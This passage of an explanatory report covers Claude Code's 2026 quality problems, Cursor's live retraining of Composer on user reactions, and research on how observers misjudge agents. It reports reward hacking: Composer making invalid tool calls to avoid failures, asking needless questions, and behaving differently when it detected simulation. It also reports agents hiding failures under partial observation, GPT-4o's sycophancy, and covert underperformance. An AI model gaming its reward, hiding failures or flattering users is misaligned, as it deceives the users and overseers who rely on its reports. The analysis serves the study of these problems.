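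The overlapping dates made the effect of each repair hard to see. After the return to high effort on 7 April, the deletion bug lasted three more days, and many subscribers were still on medium effort. If Anthropic had judged the change by whether complaints stopped that day, it might have concluded that effort hadn't mattered.

Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

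The instruction limiting reply length had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That figure covers only the instruction, and Anthropic didn't publish one for medium effort or the deletion bug.

Anthropic's published account probably left out another cause. When one user sent in examples of bad sessions, Cherny found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the medium default. Claude hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, but it had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested returning to a fixed budget as a temporary fix. One person reported a huge improvement from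 this, while another still got poor results.

Outside observers could see even less. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading files first to editing them sooner, and estimated that its thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. That was before the default changed, so medium effort can't explain the fall. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning in February, so the stored transcripts could be missing some of it. That is a fair objection to the estimate of thinking, but hiding the reasoning wouldn't have changed which files Claude read before editing.

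Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another possible explanation, that users had got used to Claude and noticed its flaws more. This may account for some complaints, but Anthropic found and fixed real faults.

In its July guide, Anthropic told users how to respond to two kinds of failure. If Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, they should raise the effort. If it had the information it needed and clearly tried but still got the answer wrong, they should choose a more capable model. This is useful process feedback, but it would have misled users affected by the deletion bug. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can look as if it isn't trying, and raising the effort wouldn't restore the reasoning Claude Code had deleted.

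The most specific feedback in April was the most useful. Anthropic credited people who had used Claude Code's feedback command or posted examples its engineers could reproduce.

### Suspicions about cost

Many users thought Anthropic had lowered the effort to save computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported speculation that the company was short of capacity after a surge in customers. Others suspected that it wanted to free computing power for Mythos, a larger model it was testing. Anthropic told Axios that neither capacity nor Mythos had driven the change, and later wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. VentureBeat described the accusation that Anthropic was throttling Claude during busy periods as unproven.

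But capacity was tight. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The company's early responses had implied that nothing was wrong, which made some users less willing to believe its later explanation.

Medium effort shortened waits, made allowances last longer and saved Anthropic computing power, but these benefits alone don't show which mattered most to the company. The return to high effort and the choice of xhigh for Opus 4.7 suggest that saving computing power wasn't its overriding aim. By then, however, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, so keeping effort low also lost the company revenue.

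### New tests and a return to medium

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence would go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually.

These measures should help catch problems like the deletion bug and the 3% drop, but they are less relevant to the change in default effort. InfoQ wrote that internal tests had missed all three problems, but according to Anthropic, those tests had indicated that medium effort would be slightly less intelligent. The company had misjudged how much users would mind the lost intelligence compared with longer waits, which coding tests can't measure. A gradual release could help if Anthropic gave different users different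 defaults and compared how many in each group changed them.

High effort remained the usual default for the next few models, including Opus 4.8 in May. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, defaults to medium. By late November it was Claude Code's default model on Anthropic's own plans and on most cloud platforms, so users there who kept the default model and effort were back on medium.

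However, the medium setting was no longer equivalent to medium in March. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the company calibrates effort levels separately for each model. In its tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or exceeded Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also start at medium in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 still starts at xhigh, and the other models with an effort setting start at high.

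Claude Code now saves a separate effort level for each model, and a general preference saved in user settings under the older system doesn't apply to Opus 5.5. Someone who chose high after the trouble in March may therefore start at medium on Opus 5.5 and have to choose high again.

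## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on users' reactions

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to complaints by changing how long their models thought. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used its customers' reactions to change what its model had learned. In March 2026 it described how it retrained Composer, the language model behind its coding agent, and released a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor became part of SpaceX in August (Cursor, 2026), and its editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

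### From a reaction to a new version

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

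0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so Tab should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users gained mainly because they saw fewer bad suggestions.

Composer is harder to score, because it reads files, runs commands and edits code before the user reacts. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of five steps:

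1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to change the model's parameters so that it earns more reward, and changes them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything. They include CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
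5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor hasn't published the reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said only that it uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. The reward may resemble two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model, which Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to the next feature suggests the user is satisfied, and pasting in an error report suggests the opposite.

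All of this is implicit feedback. Unlike TAMER's trainers, Cursor's users were just trying to get their work done.

Live training can only refine a model that is already good. Cassano pointed out that people wouldn't use a bad one, so it wouldn't get any feedback. Cursor therefore trains Composer to reason and use tools in simulated sessions first. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. A real user sees only one attempt, so if they reject it, it is hard to tell whether the agent did badly or the task was hard. Live training therefore needs a very large number of interactions to make progress.

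But real users are hard to simulate, and Composer sometimes detected that it was in an artificial environment. According to Cassano, it then behaved differently than it did with users and tried tricks to earn more reward.

### Why the reactions have to be fresh

The training method makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. Jain and colleagues explain that this calculation is only correct if the actions came from the version being trained. After one update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and see how people respond. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

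In an invented example, Composer asks a clarifying question on only the most confusing 5% of requests, and users are glad that it asked. After training on those reactions, the next version asks on 30% of requests. Many of these questions are unnecessary and irritate users. But the old data contain only the welcome questions, so a second update on the same data would push the rate even higher. Jackson and colleagues give this danger as one reason for short cycles, because training on older data is more likely to keep strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

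People's standards may also change, as they did with MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog. A user's reaction to a response from Monday's version of the agent may not reliably predict how they would judge the same response on Friday.

### What Cursor measured

Cursor A/B tested the retraining on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. The test covered people who used Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

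| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't say what they compared the retrained model with. It was presumably Composer 1.5 without the live training, or an earlier version from the same process. They also don't report the number of users, the margin of error or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 80% of edits had stayed in the codebase before, an increase of 2.28% would bring the share to 81.8% if it is relative, or 82.3% if it is in percentage points. The improvement in quality is small either way, and the delay changed most.

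An agent can also increase the share of its edits that users keep if it attempts only safe ones. For Tab, Cursor published the acceptance rate and the change in the number of suggestions. For the Composer test, it didn't publish the change in the number of edits, so we can't tell whether users kept more code in total.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first was to make invalid calls to the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, and the failure never counted against it.

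Suppose the agent gets 100 tasks. It always succeeds at 60 of them, and it succeeds at 10 of the other 40 if it tries. If it tries all 100, its success rate is 70%. If it makes a broken call on each of the 40 hard tasks instead, it completes only 60. But Cursor's training data left out broken calls, so it would show 60 successes in 60 attempts, a success rate of 100%. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

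The second case was subtler because it involved clarifying questions, which are often useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions instead. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, but didn't publish the quirk or the correction.

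A simple invented reward has the same flaw. Suppose the agent gets 0 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user undoes, and 0 for asking a question. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, the average reward for editing is −(1 − p). This is below 0 unless p is 1, so asking beats editing whenever there is any chance that the user will undo the edit.

Now change the reward so that a kept edit earns 0.4 and an undone edit loses 0.6. Editing then earns

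0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6

and is better than asking whenever p is above 60%.

| Request | Chance that the user keeps the edit | Editing, flawed reward | Editing, changed reward | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo | 95% | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Add a button | 70% | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Make the page nicer" | 40% | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |

With the changed reward, the agent fixes the typo and adds the button, but asks what the user means by a nicer page.

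This works only if each response gets its own score. Suppose the agent also gets credit for the edit it makes after the user replies, and the reply raises the chance of a kept edit to 95%. Asking is then worth 0.35, at least as much as editing immediately for each of the three requests. The agent could again ask about everything, because the reward doesn't account for the time the user spends answering.

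If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking is worth 0.25, and the agent should edit immediately only if p is above 85%. It would fix the typo and ask about the other two. Someone has to decide how large this penalty should be, as with the penalty for planning in Labiosa and Hanna's experiments.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught, because users who want to get something done will object. They compare each attempt to a bug report. The argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, which leave the user with an unfinished task. It is less convincing for clarifying questions, since a user may answer them without objecting. Cursor says it caught the problem with clarifying questions by watching the editing rate.

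Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training. Composer 2.5, a later version, had to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

### One reaction to hours of work

When Cursor described its five-hour cycle, most tasks were short and users usually reacted within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for much longer, with users returning only every few hours to judge a finished result. Such feedback would be rarer but clearer. The cycle would also have to become longer, as Cassano acknowledged, because a five-hour cycle can't include anyone's reaction to an eight-hour task. Cursor has since moved towards longer tasks with its newer models. It weighted the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7, which it trained with SpaceXAI,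 towards problems that take many hours.

A single reaction to a long task is also hard to learn from. Suppose Composer makes 300 tool calls, and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist. Composer gets a "Tool not found" error but finishes the task another way, and the user is happy. A reward for the whole task then reinforces all 300 calls, including the wrong one. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

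In principle, enough tasks would reveal the mistake. If it reduces the chance of a happy user from 50% to 49.5%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 157,000 tasks with the mistake and as many without it, by the formula used earlier for ratings of a game-playing program. Training doesn't run this test, but it has to detect the same small effect among all the other reasons why users are happy or unhappy.

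Written comments can be much more specific than a score. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a baker who hears only "4/5" and doesn't learn what was wrong with the cherries.

For Composer 2.5, which came out on 18 May 2026 according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor added what it calls targeted textual feedback:

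1. Cursor selects a message in which the model could have done better, and constructs a short hint, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
2. It inserts the hint at that point in the task and calculates how likely the model now is to generate each possible token. The model with the hint acts as the teacher.
3. It compares these probabilities with those of the same model without the hint, which acts as the student.
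4. It adjusts the parameters to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, for that turn only.

The model also still learns from the reward for the whole task.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, tested a similar method and give a formula for how strongly it pushes each token up or down:

push = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

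Suppose the student has a 60% chance of choosing the missing tool and a 30% chance of choosing a valid one, and the hint changes these to 5% and 90%. The push is ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.5 for the missing tool and ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.1 for the valid one. Where the hint makes no difference, the push is 0, so the other 299 calls change little. After training, the model should choose the right tool without a hint. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as compiling away the need for feedback.

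The hints are process feedback, but Cursor doesn't say that they came from users. Users' own words could also serve as hints. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, and the complaint becomes the hint. However, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that one message may imply several changes that apply in different situations, or may not justify any lasting change. A user who replies "just do it" to a clarifying question may want fewer questions in general, or may just be in a hurry that time.

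A hint could also address planning time directly, for example by pointing out that the agent had already read a file and didn't need to reread it. Cursor reports that it improved how Composer 2.5 matches its effort to the task, but doesn't say whether it used hints to do so.

### Can an agent learn to think less?

Learning can reduce planning, as it did for the Lund agent and for Jones's Hex programs. If Composer has learned which tool to use, it doesn't have to work this out for each task. One round of retraining also benefits every user. If a response used to take a minute, cutting the delay by 10.3% would save about six seconds, or roughly 1,700 hours over a million responses.

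But Cursor measured the delay, not how much Composer thought, so it is an inference that live retraining reduced Composer's thinking. The model may have reasoned less, made fewer tool calls, or written shorter replies. It may also have asked more questions, since a question takes less time than an edit.

Cursor also rewards speed directly in simulated training, at least since Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

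C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the model's effort, including its thinking, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. If we set k to 1 and q to 0.5 for easy arithmetic, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort then add 2 points to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to be quick on easy tasks and less strongly to cut long ones short. Cursor found that such penalties taught the model to work efficiently, for example by making several tool calls at once. The designers set the penalty, and users' reactions had no stated part in it.

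Composer 2.5 gets good results with few tokens. In Cursor's July 2026 comparison on CursorBench, it scored 63.2% with an average of 15,152 tokens per task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at maximum effort scored 63.8% with 77,370. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 62.6% with 13,329, so a model can use this few tokens without Cursor's training cycle. The comparison also can't separate the effect of live retraining from that of the length penalty or the hints.

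Hübotter and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that learning can shorten reasoning. They trained two small open models on science questions and tool use, and compared their method with one that gives every token in an answer the same credit. Their method produced answers less than a third as long on average, with an overall accuracy of 70.2%, against 66.6% for the other method. On one chemistry question, the model trained with their method answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the model trained with uniform credit wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong. But the improvement came from more precise feedback, and the experiment didn't test whether retraining more often would help.

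Shorter reasoning also has a risk. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that this kind of training can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, which may lead to more wrong answers that sound confident. A "Wait" may be filler, but it may also be the start of a correction. Users who see only a quick, confident reply may reward the model for leaving out both filler and corrections.

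Cursor could test the inference by keeping one copy of Composer fixed and retraining another on users' reactions for a few weeks, without changing the length penalty. It could then give both copies the same tasks, count the thinking tokens each uses, and check the code with tests that neither copy has seen.

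## Observers who misjudge the agent or see only part of its work

An observer can correct how an agent divides its time between planning and learning only if they can tell what went wrong. A Cursor user usually knows whether an edit is worth keeping, but may not know whether the agent planned too little or had learned a bad habit. In experiments, people watching an agent can tell fairly well whether it is improving, but they are less reliable at judging why it acts as it does, and some give it credit for luck or for a pause.

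### What people infer from watching an agent learn

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of agents learning by trial and error. The viewers imagined themselves as teachers but couldn't intervene, so their comments reflected only what they saw. In the first study, nine people watched a character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and said aloud what they thought was happening. They talked mainly about the agent's goals, its knowledge, its decisions and the way it learned. Although the researchers had asked about learning, people mentioned decisions 50 times and ways of learning only 18 times.

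In the second study, 34 participants recruited online watched clips of two simulated robots from early, midway and late in each robot's training. One robot's task was to clean up dirt without breaking vases and then leave the room. The other's was to push a box of medication across a table towards a patient. After each clip, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, rated the relevance of each theme from 1 to 7, and answered open questions. The researchers sorted 1,105 statements from 816 answers into four groups within each theme.

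| Theme | What people inferred |
|---|---|
| Goals | To complete the task; to do it well, for example quickly; to learn about the surroundings; no goal |
| Knowledge | What the task is; how to do it; what the surroundings are like; no knowledge |
| Decisions | Undirected; from experience; from expected results; no decisions |
| Learning | By exploring; from feedback; by reasoning; no learning |

People's estimates of the robots' progress rose from clip to clip, in line with the real progress. They judged early on that the cleaning robot was learning faster, and later that the other one was, which matched the rewards the robots were collecting. By the last clips, people had almost stopped saying in their explanations that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to find out about its surroundings.

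The explanations were sometimes wrong. Neither robot had a model of its task to plan with, but one participant described the cleaning robot as "calculating the right path" to the dirt. An observer who believes this might respond to a bad route by telling the robot to plan for longer, when it can't plan at all and needs more experience. In the first study, someone thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. Hilpert and colleagues didn't measure how often people were wrong. Their questions may have encouraged some of these explanations, since asking what goals a robot has suggests that it has some.

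### Credit for a plan or for luck

In her doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, Kryven (2018) tested whether people judge an agent by its plan or its result. Participants watched animated mice search mazes for a treat and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. The treat was equally likely to be on any square the mouse hadn't yet seen, so a mouse could search in the best possible order and still take a long time, or choose badly and find the treat at once.

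The twelve people in the first experiment rated efficient mice equally highly whether they were lucky or not. Of the 30 online participants in the second experiment, 19 judged the mice by how efficiently they searched and 11 by how soon they found the treat. Those 11 rated lucky efficient mice about 1.5 points higher than unlucky ones that had searched just as efficiently.

Half of the films in this experiment stopped before the mouse found anything. The 19 observers still rated good decisions higher than poor ones (3.7 to 3.4), but the 11 rated them about the same. An observer like these 11 would have approved of the Lund agent's lucky step onto b3. Luck would even out over many games, but a person who sees an agent handle only one emergency can't judge it by its average result.

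People who plan well are better judges of planning. In the third experiment, 94 people searched mazes and then rated replays of other people's searches. The more efficiently they had searched, the more their ratings distinguished efficient searches from inefficient ones, with a correlation of 0.54. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues conclude in *Plans or Outcomes* that people judge plans if they have enough context and mental capacity, and otherwise rely on results. If so, observers will rely on results most when the agent's task is too hard for them, which is also when they most need to know whether the agent planned well.

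### What a pause seems to mean

Observers may also draw conclusions from the time an agent takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, about 600 people imagined having to predict students' success or a company's sales. Each person got advice from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast, and learned how quickly it had come, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause".

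Participants thought a human colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones, but they thought an algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate. The differences were small, especially for the algorithm. In both cases they took slowness as a sign of effort, but they considered prediction difficult for a person and easy for an algorithm, so effort counted in favour of the colleague only.

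In some studies, people have rated slower programs more highly. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reached this conclusion in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, with important decisions such as parole in mind. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. People with the 2-second delay rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer. But the server was holding the answers back, so the slower ones had involved no extra thought.

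The way an answer is presented can matter a lot when people vote on it. On compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, visitors put the same question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, if a model had already answered a question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer and reusing the old one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while reused answers appeared in full almost at once.

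Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared 265 texts that had each appeared both gradually and all at once. Excluding ties, the texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called them incorrect and superficial more often when they appeared all at once. A developer who read those comments might decide that the model should think for longer or learn more facts, even though both versions had the same wording.

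A longer wait didn't help answers that appeared gradually, and Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. This effect couldn't show up in the votes when both answers were slow, because voters only compared one with the other. A developer who used only votes would therefore miss the impatience that may have driven some free users away from ChatGPT's router.

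### Hidden failures and costly displays

The people who watched the mice saw every move, but users of a chatbot or coding agent often see only part of its work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if a developer trains an agent on these users' ratings as though they had seen everything. The ratings then reflect how good the agent's behaviour looks, so the agent learns to make it look good.

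Let G be the true value of what the agent did, and G_obs the value the rater expects after seeing part of it. There are two ways for the rater to be wrong:

- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything the agent does, and compare the trained agent with the best possible one. They define two faults:

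- Deceptive inflation: the trained agent has a higher average overestimation error than the best agent, and it looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification: the trained agent has a lower average underestimation error than the best agent, but its true value is lower.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor knows more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

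They proved that if a worse agent gets the best ratings and the truly best agent does not, at least one of the two faults must be present. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. How good an agent looks on average equals its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error, so a worse agent can look better only if its overestimation error is larger than the better agent's or its underestimation error is smaller.

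In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages if an installation fails. The rater then sees an empty log, which could also mean that the agent never tried. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for a visible failure, 6 for a hidden one if the rater knows about it, and none for not trying. The rater must then be more than 5/6, or 83%, sure that an empty log hides a failure in order to rate the visible failure higher. If the rater is less sure than that, the agent learns to hide its failures.

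### A worked example with visible thinking

A chatbot's visible thinking can be a costly display of the same kind. The following numbers are invented, but the structure comes from another example by Lang and colleagues. A chatbot has three ways to respond to a question:

- It can answer at once without checking. The answer is worth 1 point.
- It can check quietly. In 80% of cases the check succeeds and the answer is worth 6. Otherwise the chatbot admits that it couldn't find out, which is worth 0.
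- It can check in the same way and show its thinking. A successful answer is then worth only 5, because the user has more to read and waits longer.

The true average values are 1 for answering at once, 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for checking quietly and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for showing the thinking, so the chatbot should check quietly.

The rater can't distinguish an unchecked answer from one that the chatbot checked quietly. Let b be the rater's probability that a plain answer was checked. A plain answer then looks worth 6b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 5b to the rater. A quiet check produces a plain answer 80% of the time, so a quiet check looks worth 0.8 × (1 + 5b) on average.

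| | Answer at once | Check quietly | Check and show thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating from a trusting rater (b = 0.8) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rating from a suspicious rater (b = 0.2) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

With the trusting rater, the chatbot learns not to check anything. Its unchecked answers look worth 5 and are worth 1, so the average overestimation error is 4, while for quiet checking it is 0. This is deceptive inflation. (It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the trusting rater slightly underestimates quiet checking.)

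With the suspicious rater, the chatbot learns to show its thinking every time. This is overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 3.2 to 0 but the true value also falls, from 4.8 to 4. The chatbot switches between the two faults at b = 0.6, where 1 + 5b equals 4. Quiet checking is never the best-rated choice at any level of trust. Even a rater with complete trust would prefer an unchecked answer, because it never ends in an admission of failure.

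So the chatbot's planning time depends on how much the rater trusts it, not on the question's difficulty. The example also assumes that visible thinking proves the chatbot checked its answer. If the chatbot could write convincing thinking without checking, the result would always look worth 5 but be worth 0, because the user would read a long display and get an unchecked answer.

People tend to take displays of thinking as evidence of work. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's thinking commonly took the time it spent as a sign of effort, and some who used an emotionally supportive chatbot felt it was pausing to think about them. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute finds that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what AI systems do. Raters may also miss work that an agent leaves out. OpenAI's *Covert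 underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that a model did less on some tasks without saying so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user may see a whole answer and still misjudge it because its effects come later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

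The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Since several changes went out together, OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

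Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's usual tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision.

More ratings wouldn't have corrected the bias towards agreeable answers, just as they couldn't correct a rater's dislike of waiting. Flattery was a form of reward hacking, like Composer's needless questions. Ratings of thinking time could go wrong in the same way, since a user may rate an instant answer highly and discover the mistake a year later, after the rating has entered the training data.

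### Rating the steps

If observers reward luck, the obvious remedy is to have them rate the agent's steps instead of its results. Many people can do this. In Kryven's study, 19 of the 30 participants recognised good decisions in films that stopped before the outcome.

Feedback on each step of the work, rather than only on the result, can improve training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one program on these marks and another on whether the final answers were correct, then had each program pick the best of many solutions to new problems. The program trained on the step marks picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the other.

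A step in a mathematical solution is often right or wrong by itself, but a step in a plan may make sense only to someone who can plan as far ahead as the agent. The other 11 participants in Kryven's experiment couldn't tell good steps from bad ones, so their ratings of steps would have been of little use.

The raters also need to see the steps the agent actually took. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) explicitly does not treat a language model's written reasoning as a faithful record of its computation. If raters reward reasoning that only looks careful, the model may learn to write more of it, as the chatbot did for the suspicious rater.

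### Giving raters tools and time

Raters who lack the skill or time to follow a plan may do better with training, more time or a clearer view of the agent's reasoning. Kryven's third experiment offers some support for training. After searching mazes themselves, even people who said they judged by results rated good unfinished searches higher than poor ones (3.35 versus 2.98). The comparable group in the second experiment, who hadn't practised, saw no difference. But the two experiments used different people and films, so practice may not explain why the results differed.

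How much time the human evaluators have probably matters too. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which training led to deceptive behaviour when evaluators saw only part of the work or had limited time.

The evidence that tools help observers is weaker. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two ways of turning a model's reasoning into a diagram. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text, and 16 and 17 with the two kinds of diagram. The questions were easy to check, so the diagrams could hardly have improved the results. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) gave 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning to read, and average ratings of how well they understood it ranged from 3.46 to 4.56. Some kinds were clearly easier to follow, but people who can follow an argument may still miss a mistake in it.

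Showing people an AI's reasoning can even make them worse judges of its advice. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with advice from an AI that they knew lacked a crucial piece of information they had. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief explanation, and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The explanations made them rely less on their own knowledge, even though they had good reason to use it. A developer should therefore test a tool that shows raters the AI's reasoning on answers with known errors, and count how many more errors raters catch with the tool than without it.

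### Checking ratings against measured results

Raters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, so their ratings need an independent check. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers, one of which was objectively better. Many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. A developer who knows which answers are correct can find these ratings and give them less weight.

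If a developer can't measure every answer, inspecting a random sample may be enough. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining a few expensive ratings from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who don't. In the chatbot example, suppose that the developer fully inspects a share a of the answers and rates those at their true value. With the trusting rater, the average ratings become

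- answering at once: 5 − 4a
- checking quietly: 4 + 0.8a

Quiet checking gets the highest average rating once a, the share of answers the developer inspects, is above about 21%. With the suspicious rater, quiet checking averages 1.6 + 3.2a points and has to beat visible thinking, which gets 4, so the developer has to inspect more than 75% of the answers. With these numbers, correcting hidden failures therefore takes far fewer random checks than correcting excessive displays. The checks work only if the chatbot can't predict which answers the developer will inspect.

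Measurement also covers only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, but not for sycophancy. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user tests looked good. This gives weight to warnings about problems that no test covers, but someone still has to decide which impressions to believe.

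### Modelling the rater's errors

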